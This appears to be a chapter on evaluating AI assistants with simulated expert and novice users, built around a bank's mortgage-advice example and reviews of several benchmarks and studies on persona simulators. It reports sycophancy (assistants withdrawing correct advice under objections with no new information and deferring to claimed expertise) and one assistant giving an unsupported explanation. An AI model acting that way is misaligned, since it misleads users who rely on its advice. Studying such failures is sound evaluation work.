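These runs illustrate the argument well, but they aren't independent evidence for it. Zheng and colleagues scripted the contrast by instructing the expert to be distrustful, so the runs can't show that skilled cooks really are. They also can't show whether skill or trust made the difference, because both changed at once, along with some other preferences. For the mortgage test, the bank could separate the effects of skill and trust by adding a trusting expert and a sceptical novice.

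The script also made the contrast larger than it seems to be among people. Simulated novices completed 25% of their tasks and simulated experts 100%. In the study's nearest human comparison, people's success rate without an assistant rose from 50% in their first games to 79% in their last.

### Where the simple division fails

Experts can make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly says that the 3% charge applies to the whole overpayment. The expert objects, and the assistant corrects itself before giving its final recommendation. A judge who scores only that recommendation will record a success, although a novice would have believed the mistake.

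In the exam study, experts got 68% right and novices 49% on questions where they consulted the ordinary version of the assistant. Both groups used the same assistant, so much of the difference probably came from what the experts already knew.

Zheng and colleagues guard against a similar problem in their cooking test. When they have the simulated cook make a mistake to see whether the assistant notices, they forbid the cook to fix it: "Repairing it yourself hides the assistant's failure and ruins the test." In the bank's test, the expert should still be free to object, because the test needs to show how the assistant responds to objections. The judge should therefore record both the assistant's first and last answers and note who found the mistake. The bank can also simulate a customer who, like Google's EVALUATOR, supplies all the facts but never corrects anything.

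Novices can also test an assistant's depth. The bank's novice revealed a serious gap in its financial advice by not mentioning their spending. A good adviser knows that the right overpayment depends on how much money the customer would have left.

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this kind of failure in questions about Indian mutual funds. They chose the subject because its product types and tax rules are precise enough for them to compute the right answer for every possible reading of a question. When a question left out a fact about the investor, weaker assistants assumed a default or used an outdated tax rule. Requiring the assistant to have the missing fact didn't guarantee that it would use that fact.

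Automatic checks against the data passed these answers because the numbers were real. The bank's judge could make the same mistake. The £12,000 allowance in the novice's conversation is accurate, so a judge that only compares figures with the bank's rules would find nothing wrong. The judge also needs to check whether the assistant asked about other savings and whether the novice's reply changed the recommendation. Yadav and colleagues set out to show how such failures arise, not how common they are, so the bank would have to measure their frequency itself.

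Users can also falsely claim expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of three small open models on questions from US medical licensing exams. The models received the same wrong hint from users who claimed to be anything from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell further as the claimed expertise rose. Larger models may well behave differently.

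The bank needs to separate the effect of claimed expertise from the effect of the opinion itself. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) has a suitable design, in which some users state a wrong belief without describing themselves, and others add that they are at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level. The bank's simulated customers could all insist that fixed-rate mortgages never carry an early repayment charge. One would say nothing about themselves, another would say they were buying their first home, and a third would claim to have been a mortgage adviser for 20 years.

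The assistant can look up the charge, so it should give every customer the same answer. If it gives in only to the supposed adviser, it is trusting a job title over the bank's own rules. Testing with the ordinary expert persona wouldn't reveal this, because that persona's knowledge is correct. The bank needs a simulated customer who has an expert's vocabulary and confidence but is wrong about one specific thing.

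## The same task with different users

If experts and novices test different abilities, an assistant's score on a task should depend on which user asks. PersonaChatBench, the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, tests this by giving 20 assistants 806 tasks in six subject areas and changing only the simulated user.

| Area | Tasks | Personas | What counts as task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 200 | 5 | Covering the points a doctor should ask about |
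| Coding | 100 | 6 | A program that passes every hidden test |
| Mathematics | 205 | 6 | A correct solution with a valid argument |
| Finance | 97 | 6, plus 5 written for each question | Points on an expert's checklist |
| Customer service | 132 | 8 | The right decision, look-ups and ending under the company's policy |
| Travel | 72 | 5 | Recording the best flight, hotel or other option |

Every task also has a neutral user. One model, GPT-6 Luna, plays most of the users and does most of the judging.

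The method depends on matching. Write $Y_{a,i,p}$ for assistant $a$'s score on task $i$ with persona $p$. The gap between personas $p$ and $q$ is the average difference over the $n$ tasks that have a score with both:

$$\Delta_a(p,q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_{a,i,p} - Y_{a,i,q}\right)$$

A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. Outside mathematics, the shared first reply also removes some of the luck.

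Averaged over all the assistants, the best and worst user conditions were 9.0 points out of 100 apart in customer service, 8.1 in coding, 7.0 in health, 3.1 in finance and 1.6 in mathematics.

### Scoring what the user asked for

Each persona card lists a few needs, such as a plain-language explanation of unfamiliar terms. Deng and colleagues set these needs, and the criteria for meeting them, before any conversation starts. The simulated user doesn't follow the list as a script and may end the conversation without mentioning some of the needs.

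The judge scores a need only if the user expressed it and the assistant then had a chance to respond. A need earns 1 if the assistant satisfied it, 0.5 if it did so partly and 0 if it didn't. If $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the credits for the $m$ needs that the judge could score, the conversation's needs satisfaction is

$$S = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

Suppose the bank's novice has three needs: plain language, one question at a time and a clear recommendation. The novice asks for plain language and gets it, then asks for a recommendation and gets one buried among alternatives. They never mention wanting one question at a time. The score leaves out this unexpressed need instead of counting it as zero, so the result is 100 × (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75.

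This is fair to the assistant, which can't see the card, but it makes the score depend on how much the simulated user says. A persona may therefore seem to have no effect because the simulated user said little. In travel, a persona called the concise planner expressed 8.6% of its needs when GPT-6 Luna played it, and lowered the task score by 1.4 points compared with the neutral user. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the same persona with Claude Opus 5.5 as the assistant, it expressed 67.1% of its needs and lowered the score by 14.8 points. The second result comes from a single run with a different assistant, so the change of simulator may not explain all of the difference.

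Rankings by needs satisfaction also require caution because the number of scored conversations varies by model. In coding, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.5, but only 24 of its 600 persona conversations had a score. Each of the two Gemini models had scores for all 600.

### What patients volunteer

In the health tasks, the assistant plays a doctor and the simulated user plays a patient or caregiver. Each case has about 27 private facts on average, such as symptoms, test results and past illnesses, and about 13 points that the doctor should cover. The facts stay the same for every persona. The personas combine five traits, each set to high or low:

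| Persona | Medical familiarity | Initial trust | Privacy concern | Patience | Initiative | Points covered | Facts obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive novice | Low | High | Low | High | Low | 51.9% | 52.8% |
| Informed questioner | High | Low | Low | High | High | 57.9% | 67.9% |
| Private, time-conscious novice | Low | High | High | Low | Low | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Guarded, time-conscious novice | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | 51.2% | 52.3% |
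| Informed contributor | High | High | Low | High | High | 58.1% | 67.6% |
| Neutral patient | – | – | – | – | – | 55.9% | 63.7% |

On matched cases, assistants covered 7.08 percentage points more with the informed contributor than with the private, time-conscious novice (95% interval 6.37 to 7.80), or roughly one extra point per case. They also obtained 15.93 percentage points more of the facts (15.05 to 16.78), or roughly four extra facts per case. All 20 assistants covered more with the informed contributor.

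A consultation about eyesight with GPT-6 Sol shows how this happens. The private novice asked to focus on what to do next. The assistant told them, and the conversation ended after they had disclosed only 27% of the facts. After the same first reply, the informed contributor mentioned uncorrected long-sightedness and later gave measurements. The assistant used these details to refine its recommendation, and this user disclosed 77% of the facts. Coverage was 27% with the novice and 69% with the informed contributor.

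Needs satisfaction was 100 in both conversations. The novice had asked for a short answer about next steps and got one. The same failure could happen with a bank customer who writes "just tell me what to do". An assistant that did so would satisfy the customer without learning that the £15,000 is their only savings. GPT-6 Sol did this often enough in health conversations to have one of the highest needs scores (98.5) and one of the lowest coverage scores (41.0).

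The scoring adds to the effect because a doctor can get credit for information the patient volunteers, without having to ask for it. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 treated a patient who had back pain after moving something heavy. The informed contributor volunteered examination findings and the results of blood tests and an MRI scan, and coverage was 90%. The novice had the same results on their fact sheet but didn't mention them, and coverage was 55%. Some of this gap may come from how the model plays a novice, since a real patient who has had an MRI scan would probably mention it.

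In the table, the receptive novice, who is neither private nor in a hurry, does about as badly as the novice who is both, so privacy and impatience seem to explain little of the gap. The large difference is between the three personas with low familiarity and low initiative and the two with high familiarity and high initiative. Since these two traits always go together in the five cards, we can't tell from the results whether patients got a better consultation because they understood medicine or because they volunteered information.

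### Programs that pass and explanations that don't

In coding, the simulated user asks for help with a hard programming problem, and the assistant submits a final program after at most five replies. Deng and colleagues looked at 4,594 persona conversations in which the program passed and the judge had scored at least one need. In 2,014 of them (43.8%), the assistant met at least one need only partly or not at all. They give the rate for three of the personas:

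| Persona | Wants | Programs that passed | Passing conversations with an unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed typed professional | Documented, modular code with explicit data types | 81.4% | 22.3% |
| Examples-first learner | A concrete walkthrough in accessible language | 89.5% | 64.9% |
| Plain-language technologist | Trade-offs explained without jargon | 88.4% | 66.7% |

The assistant served the learner better than the professional, judging only by the programs. But when the learner asked for a walkthrough, the assistant failed to give an adequate one 36.0% of the time. It failed to acknowledge the learner's difficulty 39.5% of the time, though this criterion is strict and a patient, polite reply can fail it.

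Some of the walkthroughs were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that added up the largest and smallest values in every short stretch of a list. The program passed, and the assistant worked through an example to the correct total of 19. But it told the learner that one subtraction removed stretches that were too long, when it actually removed ones that began before the start of the list. Hidden tests can't catch this kind of mistake. The bank's assistant could also recommend overpaying with £7,500 and give the novice a false reason.

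The 43.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary programming. Deng and colleagues used the results of earlier runs to choose the 100 problems from 200, and they picked 46 because two assistants had written passing code that left a need unmet. The total also gives more weight to assistants with more scored conversations.

The professional's low pass rate is also misleading because of a grading error. Programs with explicit data types often begin with a special line that Python accepts only near the top of a file. The grading software put its own lines above it, and all 242 programs that contained the line failed. With Grok 4.6, this lowered the professional's pass rate to 63%, compared with 93% for a persona who prefers minimal code. After Deng and colleagues repaired the grader and rescored the affected programs, the professional's rate rose to 92%, reducing the gap from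 30 points to one. They corrected only this comparison, so the 81.4% in the table is probably too low. When a persona changes the form of an answer in a way that breaks the grader, the low score can be mistaken for evidence that the assistant serves that kind of user badly.

Mathematics tutors were better at demonstrating a method than at giving a hint and letting the student try. Students who wanted a demonstration gave them an average of 86.6 for meeting that need, compared with 75.3 from students who wanted a hint, and all 20 assistants scored higher with the students who wanted a demonstration. One student had to add up the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 and asked for a hint about setting up the sum. GPT-6 Luna wrote out the whole sum and left the student only to evaluate it. It got a perfect task score because the answer was right, but no credit for the hint.

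### Advice that gives way

The finance questions come with experts' checklists, which Deng and colleagues adapted for longer conversations. Most items count if the assistant covers them in any reply. Items about the recommendation count only if the assistant still makes that recommendation at the end. In the bank's test, a mention of the 3% charge would count wherever it appeared, but "keep £7,500 as emergency savings" would count only if the assistant still advised it at the end.

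Most items count if they appear in any of the assistant's replies, which favors longer conversations. Neutral users left after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for users with personas. Conversations with personas scored about 2 points higher on average, and almost all of the gain came from these items. The assistant had more chances to mention something it had missed, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean it gave better advice.

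Users who challenged the advice had the opposite effect on the recommendation. Because every persona continued from the same first reply, Deng and colleagues could check whether later messages undid something the assistant had got right. They compared persona conversations with neutral ones that had ended after that reply. Two personas questioned the answer: a sceptical questioner who wants to see the reasoning, and a confident contrarian who disagrees on instinct. With these two, assistants lost 14.9% of the recommendation items they had already earned. With the other four shared personas, they lost 5.9%, about what inconsistent judging alone would produce.

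In one question, an oil producer worried about big losses if prices fall asks which product their bank probably offered. The expert answer is a put option, which would let the producer sell at a guaranteed minimum price. GPT-6 Astra gave this answer in its first reply. The contrarian doubted it and asked what pointed to a put option, but added no facts. The assistant withdrew its answer, and its task score was 53.4, compared with 64.8 with the neutral user. The judge marked all three of the contrarian's needs as satisfied. Of the 17 assistants that named the put option to the neutral user, 16 withdrew it with the contrarian.

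The contrarian had a point, because other contracts also protect against falling prices, so an assistant that backed down was not necessarily wrong. But the case shows that an assistant can score well on needs satisfaction by giving in. If the bank's assistant dropped the emergency savings when a customer asked "Why not put it all in?", the customer might well get the responsive, well-explained reply they wanted. The bank should therefore report separately how often the assistant keeps a correct recommendation after an objection that contains no new information. It should also try the objection with novices, since the contrarian's card describes a way of arguing and requires no financial knowledge.

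### Right decisions and wrong endings

In customer service, one persona is a customer who doubts facts they have just stated, such as a purchase date, and wants the assistant to check the record. Assistants completed 78.7% of these customers' cases, the highest rate for any persona, but the needs satisfaction score was only 37.1, the lowest. The assistants usually accepted the customer's self-correction and moved on.

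Deng and colleagues' more detailed analysis of 14 assistants helps to explain this. Assistants met the need 85.7% of the time in the 12 cases where the customer misremembers something and the policy already requires a check, but only 25.7% of the time in the other 120. So they were mostly following the policy, not responding to the customer's doubt. A first-time buyer who writes "I think my rate is 5%, but I might be wrong" needs the bank's assistant to say where to find the rate, but the assistant could easily get full marks for its advice while ignoring the buyer's doubt.

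Other personas made assistants end cases wrongly after making the right decision. A customer named Crystal had lost her free-returns service by mistake. All 20 assistants restored it. Under the policy, they should then have closed the case, but this persona wants reasons, so she asked why the mistake had happened. Three assistants told her it was a system error and closed the case, though one added an unsupported detail about an update. The other 17 passed her to a manager and failed. The 14 assistants completed 7.5 percentage points fewer cases with this persona than with the neutral customer.

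A customer who gives up early had almost as large an effect (7.2 points) for the opposite reason. When the policy requires the assistant to refuse a request and then pass it to a manager, this customer leaves after the refusal, before the assistant can pass the request on. In those cases, completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%.

In the travel tasks, the user's wishes can conflict with the task score, because an assistant earns credit only for options it formally records. GPT-6 Luna found a suitable flight and hotel for one traveller, who asked it to keep both provisional. It did, and got full marks for needs satisfaction but zero for the task. With the neutral traveller, it recorded the same flight and hotel and got full marks for the task. Deng and colleagues sensibly leave travel out of their overall comparison of task success.

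### When the user writes the opening request

A fixed opening request makes comparisons cleaner, but it hides what different people leave out when they first ask for help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) let the simulated user write the opening request. Nine assistants that operate a web browser did 74 tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email. Each task came once with its original instruction and once in the words of each of four personas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person in a hurry.

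Assistants completed 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the personas' requests, including 50.4% for experts and 40.2% for older adults. A requirement the user never mentioned was the main cause in 22.9% of the older adults' conversations that scored below the original, and in 6.2% of the experts'. This supports the idea that less expert users leave more out, although the groups also differ in age, education, income and time pressure.

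Overall, the assistant's mistakes were a more common problem than omission. In 59.9% of the conversations that lost points, it acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. In another 11.2%, the assistant correctly stopped because the user had asked to review a draft or finish the job themselves, but the checker recorded a failure. This happened more often with experts, in 20.2% of their lower-scoring conversations. A bank whose personas write their own openings should therefore score the assistant against both what each customer asked for and the standard answer.

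Requiring the assistant to ask a question before acting didn't help. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra, and completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across the main experiment, only 24% of the assistants' questions were about a requirement the user had left out. The bank's assistant needs to ask about emergency savings, and requiring it to ask a question wouldn't ensure that it asks that one.

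### Which gaps to trust

Some of the most striking gaps in PersonaChatBench are the largest Deng and colleagues found among many. In coding, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 93% of problems with the examples-first learner and 76% with the detailed typed professional. Six personas form 15 pairs, so 20 assistants give up to 300 gaps to choose from. If every persona had the same 88% chance of success on each of the 100 problems, the largest of those gaps would typically be around 13 points by luck. This assumes that conversations are independent, and the shared problems and first replies should reduce the figure somewhat. The professional's score also includes uncorrected grading of the kind that produced the false gap with Grok. The average gap in health is much better evidence because it comes from 3,887 matched pairs and was in the same direction for every assistant.

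The choice of tasks also inflates some gaps. For finance, Deng and colleagues started with 361 questions and kept 97, mainly those on which different clients had repeatedly led to different scores. This is a good way to find problems worth studying, but the results are a poor guide to how much the user matters in an average financial question.

The check on the simulated users is also limited, because it doesn't test whether they behave like real people. A model audits each conversation for invented facts, leaked answers and behaviour that contradicts the card. In the five areas with an overall verdict, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed, which shows that the simulated users mostly followed their cards.

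A simulated user can pass the audit without showing its assigned traits, because the auditor doesn't count a missing trait as a contradiction. Health has a separate measure for this. The informed contributor showed about 81% of the traits it had an opportunity to show, while the guarded, time-conscious novice showed 18%. That novice differs from the private, time-conscious one only in trust, and their average coverage differed by 0.2 points. Trust may have little effect on coverage, or the simulated patient may rarely have acted distrustful.

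*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the simulated users themselves, checking whether a trait changes what they do as well as how they sound. Each trait appears in a long profile but not in the task. For example, a simulated vegan asks for dinner ideas, and a scripted assistant keeps suggesting animal products, such as having salmon for just one night. The simulated user passes only if it consistently refuses.

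The best of 20 model versions, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks. GPT-6 Luna, which plays most of PersonaChatBench's users, passed 59.8%. It passed 74.4% of tasks that tested one trait but only 45.7% of those that tested several. PersonaChatBench's cards are shorter and state the relevant behaviour openly, so they are probably easier to follow, but a persona that combines low knowledge, impatience and a concern for privacy is still a demanding role for this model.

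### A comparison that would isolate expertise

Huang and colleagues choose one trait at a time and pair it with a contrasting value that should lead to a different choice. The bank could do the same with expertise, but it would have to vary what customers know separately from what they volunteer. In the health personas, the two always changed together.

This takes four personas. Two know about mortgages and two don't. In each pair, one customer volunteers every relevant figure and the other gives figures only when the assistant asks. Let $Y$ be the average score, with E for expert, N for novice, V for volunteering and A for answering only when asked. The usual comparison between a forthcoming expert and a reticent novice then splits into two parts:

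$$Y_{E,V} - Y_{N,A} = (Y_{E,V} - Y_{N,V}) + (Y_{N,V} - Y_{N,A})$$

The first bracket is the effect of knowledge when both customers volunteer everything, and the second is the effect of disclosure when both are novices. The health study measured only the left-hand side, combined with the effects of some other traits. The fourth persona, an expert who gives the figures only when asked, shows whether knowledge matters more or less when the assistant has to ask for them.

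Everything else on the cards should be identical, including trust, patience, message length, needs and the rule for when to leave. All four users should have the novice's version of the fact sheet, so that they can disclose the same facts. The experts would also get a list of mortgage concepts they know. The opening has to suit all four users too. In PersonaChatBench's finance tasks, the auditor rejected 21.9% of conversations with a client who was new to finance, mostly because the fixed opening question was in expert language. The bank's opening about having "some money put by" avoids this problem.

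Testers should score the assistant mainly on whether its final recommendation is right, because a score for coverage would favour whichever customer talked longer. They should also record how many facts each customer disclosed and when. If the expert told to wait for questions discloses more than the novice given the same instruction, the comparison has failed, regardless of the scores.

The testers should choose the comparison before they see any results and repeat it over many mortgage cases. They would need nearly 300 independent conversations per persona to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% with reasonable reliability. Matching the cases across personas should reduce that number.

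This design removes one real advantage of expertise, which is knowing what to volunteer. To find out whether novices get worse advice overall, the bank should still compare a typical expert with a typical novice. The developers can use the four-way comparison to work out what to fix. If most of the gap comes from disclosure, the assistant needs to ask better questions. If the gap remains when both customers supply the same facts, the developers should look at how the assistant explains its advice and whether it relies on the customer to catch its mistakes.

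## Why language models play novices badly

A language model told to play someone new to mortgages retains its knowledge of how mortgages work. Even GPT-4, an old model, scored 99.3% on a financial literacy test, according to *GPT has become financially literate* (2023). *Competence leakage* occurs when a simulated user shows knowledge or reasoning that its persona shouldn't have.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "competence paradox". Developers train models to be capable and to correct themselves, but testers ask them to show partial knowledge and keep making mistakes. A prompt can tell a model to hide its knowledge but can't remove it.

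Assistant training makes this worse because it rewards correct, articulate answers. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites earlier research finding that simulated users tend to slip back into the assistant role and write long, polite explanations. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used DeepSeek R1 to simulate non-experts who would sometimes answer "DontKnow", because the researchers couldn't get Claude or GPT-5 to do so.

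### The novice who asks about the charge

The bank's novice isn't supposed to know that repaying early can cost money. Suppose the assistant asks for the mortgage balance and the amount saved, and the novice writes, "120k left and I've got 15k saved. would they charge me for paying some off early?" The message sounds like a novice's, but it brings up the charge before the assistant does. The assistant then gives good advice and the judge records a success, even though the conversation didn't test whether the assistant would mention the charge unprompted.

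Other leaks are harder to spot. The model's financial knowledge might lead the simulated novice to volunteer the important detail that the £15,000 is their only savings, or to understand a poor explanation of fixed deals immediately. A rubric that checks for the words "early repayment charge" would miss both.

Leakage also makes novices and experts look more alike. If $E$ and $N$ are the assistant's true success rates with experts and novices, and a share $\lambda$ of novice conversations leak so badly that the assistant does as well as with an expert, then

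$$\text{measured gap} = (1-\lambda)(E-N)$$

If the true rates are 90% for experts and 60% for novices, and leaks occur in 40% of novice conversations, the bank would measure 72% for novices and a gap of 18 points instead of 30.

### A reading test for simulated ten-year-olds

In an open conversation, it's hard to say what a real novice would have known. Balog and Bakken (2026) avoided this problem in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* by using a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. The pupils gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about short texts. Balog and Bakken gave six models the same test and told them to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly".

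Balog and Bakken compared the models with half of the pupils, who got 68.7% right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% right. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference to the two models they tried it on.

| | Average score | Distance from the pupils' score distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
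| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 if two groups' scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Random guessing did better than every model because this measure takes account of the spread of scores. Real pupils' scores varied a lot, and so did the guessers', so they overlapped more than those of the simulated pupils, nearly all of whom scored close to 100%. Guessing still wasn't a good imitation of a child, since its average was 31 points too low. The models' averages were 27 to 30 points too high.

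The stronger models did worse at playing a ten-year-old because they made fewer mistakes of their own. The prompt doesn't specify which mistakes a child makes, so to play the part well, a model would have to work out which questions a child would miss and deliberately get them wrong. The models apparently did very little of this.

### Taking the text away

To solve this, Balog and Bakken restricted what the model can see when it answers. First, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, without seeing the questions. The software then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. One question was what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love. If the colour isn't among the facts it wrote down, the simulated pupil has to guess. Balog and Bakken took the limit of four from research on adults' working memory rather than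 tuning it to the pupils' scores.

This reduced the error in the average score from 27–30 points to 3–13 points, and the distance from the pupils' distribution from 0.63–0.77 to 0.09–0.19. In a second version, the model saw each question first and picked out two facts to answer it, like a child scanning the text. The model's scores were still 23 to 28 points too high.

Balog and Bakken also tried some simpler methods on two models. The last column shows how closely the simulated pupils' ranking of the questions by difficulty matched the real pupils', where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.3 70B first, then the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

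| Method | Error in average score (points) | Distance from the pupils' distribution | Match in difficulty ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27.9 / 28.5 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
| Prompt for a weak reader | 27.7 / 7.3 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.32 |
| Random answer flipping | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Four facts kept at random | 0.4 / 3.0 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.26 |
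| Four facts chosen by the model | 3.7 / 3.1 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

The prompt for a weak reader instructed the model to answer about two in three questions correctly. Llama did not follow this instruction, while Gemini did and performed fairly well. The researchers also tried random flipping, which changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils'. This reproduced the distribution almost as well as the four-fact method, but the flipped answers bore almost no relation to which questions children find hard. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like a child.

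In random dropout, the model wrote down 12 facts and the software kept four at random. This worked about as well as letting the model choose four, so most of the benefit comes from limiting the number of facts.

I'm less impressed by the last column, where the two halves of the real pupils matched each other at 0.85 but the best result for any model and method was 0.37. Random guessing reached 0.32, probably because guessers, like pupils, do worst on questions with several boxes to tick. The simulated pupils got roughly the right number of questions wrong, but often not the ones real children got wrong.

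### Simulated pupils in conversation

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) looked for leakage in 130 conversations between real teachers and simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil messages in total. Each pupil had a detailed profile. Raphael, for example, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, the simulated Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 his method gives.

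Xu and colleagues call this *knowledge leakage*. In *metacognition leakage*, the simulated pupil recognizes their own mistakes when they shouldn't be able to. When offered a hint, one such pupil replied that he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time.

Human annotators marked 488 places where a simulated pupil broke their profile. Knowledge leakage accounted for 36.5% of the violations in an addition task, 66.9% in a subtraction task and 55.4% in a science task, and metacognition leakage for another 8% to 12%. The sample included only conversations with at least one violation, so these figures don't show how often simulated pupils leak. In some violations, the pupil was less able than the profile specified. One, for example, couldn't attempt a sum that he should have been able to do by his own method.

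The researchers then selected leaks from the subtraction and science tasks and recreated the moment before each one in four ways. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, broke the profile again.

| What the model saw | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher's question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, pasted into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
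| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with its own earlier replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Testers who check a novice persona with single questions will therefore probably underestimate leakage. Part of the increase may occur because the replayed conversations already contain leaks, which the model then continues.

More capable models generally broke the profile less often, the opposite of what happened in the reading test. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, because the researchers chose cases in which it had already failed. But another plausible reason for the difference is that Raphael's profile states exactly which wrong method to use, and stronger models are better at following exact instructions, while the reading prompt left the model to choose its own mistakes. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In the three versions with a conversation,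 GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more with high reasoning effort than with none.

Simulated students also give up their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven open models play students who had given a wrong answer. The teacher's feedback addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one or said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the rates at which the student switched to the right answer in these three cases, the selective flip score is

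$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A believable student would score well above zero. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, for a score of 0.10. It mostly responded to any sign of disapproval by solving the problem properly.

However, the prompt gave the model only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, so the model had no particular false belief to portray. Training on examples of good behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56. The bank can at least state the false belief in its prompt. A novice who thinks early repayment is always free shouldn't work out the charge just because the assistant writes "that's not quite right".

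### Giving the novice a boundary

Yuan and colleagues argue that every simulator should explicitly specify what the student knows and can use, what causes their mistakes, and how, if at all, this changes during the conversation. They propose five levels for reporting how much of this a simulator specifies, from E0 (nothing) to E4 (a state learned from or calibrated against real students).

The prompt "You are new to mortgages" is at level E0. The bank's longest novice persona is at E1 because it sets a fixed boundary by listing what the customer does and doesn't know. At E2, the simulator updates the student's knowledge according to an outside measure of progress. At E3, stable misconceptions determine the mistakes, so a customer who believes that early repayment is free would make every decision based on that belief. The proposal is theoretical, but it suggests a useful check. A simulated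 novice who doesn't know about early repayment charges shouldn't suddenly understand them when the assistant calls them "exit fees".

A model may not follow even a clear boundary on what its character knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used 480 short scenes to test whether models respect such boundaries. In one scene, the model's character overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where a mirror is hidden. The character doesn't understand Spanish, but when a companion asks about the conversation, the model gives away the hiding place anyway. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang counted how often the model named the hidden fact from a near-identical scene.

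After this correction, 11 open-weight models had a leak rate of 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 points when the character couldn't hear it. Most of the models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. Five of six commercial models had rates of at most 9 points, but a low rate sometimes depended on the format of the prompt. Changing the format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points.

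Zhang completely stopped the leaks in the open-weight models by replacing each hidden fact with what the character could observe. The characters could still report everything they were allowed to know. The bank's fact sheet already leaves out the 3% charge to prevent this kind of leak.

The list of things the novice doesn't know is a harder case, because it mentions that the bank may charge for early repayment. Deleting that line removes the reminder, but the model still has information about such charges from its training, and the prompt no longer instructs it not to mention them. Zhang's scenes don't show which version works better, because their hidden facts appeared only in the prompt. The bank should try both and count how often the novice mentions a charge before the assistant does. It could also add a step from one of Cao and Huang's simulators, in which the model weighs reasons for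 answering and refusing before it writes a reply.

### Models that aren't trained as assistants

Another option is a *pretrained* or "base" model, which has learned to continue text, most of it written by people, but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The tester gives it the conversation so far, and it writes what the user might say next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open base models with versions of the same models trained as assistants.

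The most relevant difference for the bank is how much they disclose. In a travel-planning task, users had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When first asked how they were, the human and the base model said they were well, but the assistant-trained model asked for places with outdoor seating. Assistant-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Some of this gap comes from the counting method, because the assistant-trained models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to spot.

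A base model would therefore probably be better at playing a customer who doesn't mention the £15,000 until asked, though it wouldn't necessarily know any less. Kang and colleagues say that base models, too, struggle to "unknow" things, and that they make many typical human mistakes but usually less often than people do. Base models can also wander off topic or lose track of what the user wanted.

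Kang and colleagues pair a base model with an assistant-trained model to keep the simulated user on track. The base model writes several possible messages, and the assistant-trained model picks one but can't change it. They are also exploring a supervisor that estimates how likely such a user is to know a given fact and lets the base model use that fact at the same rate. If one in five of the bank's customers has heard of early repayment charges, for example, the same could be true of one in five simulated novices.

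Developers can also train a model specifically to play users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) tests such models by having the simulated user open with a quiz question and checking whether the user's next message gives away the answer. The bank could adapt this test by having its simulated novice ask what "early repayment charge" means and checking whether the novice's next message explains the term.

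### From schoolchildren to bank customers

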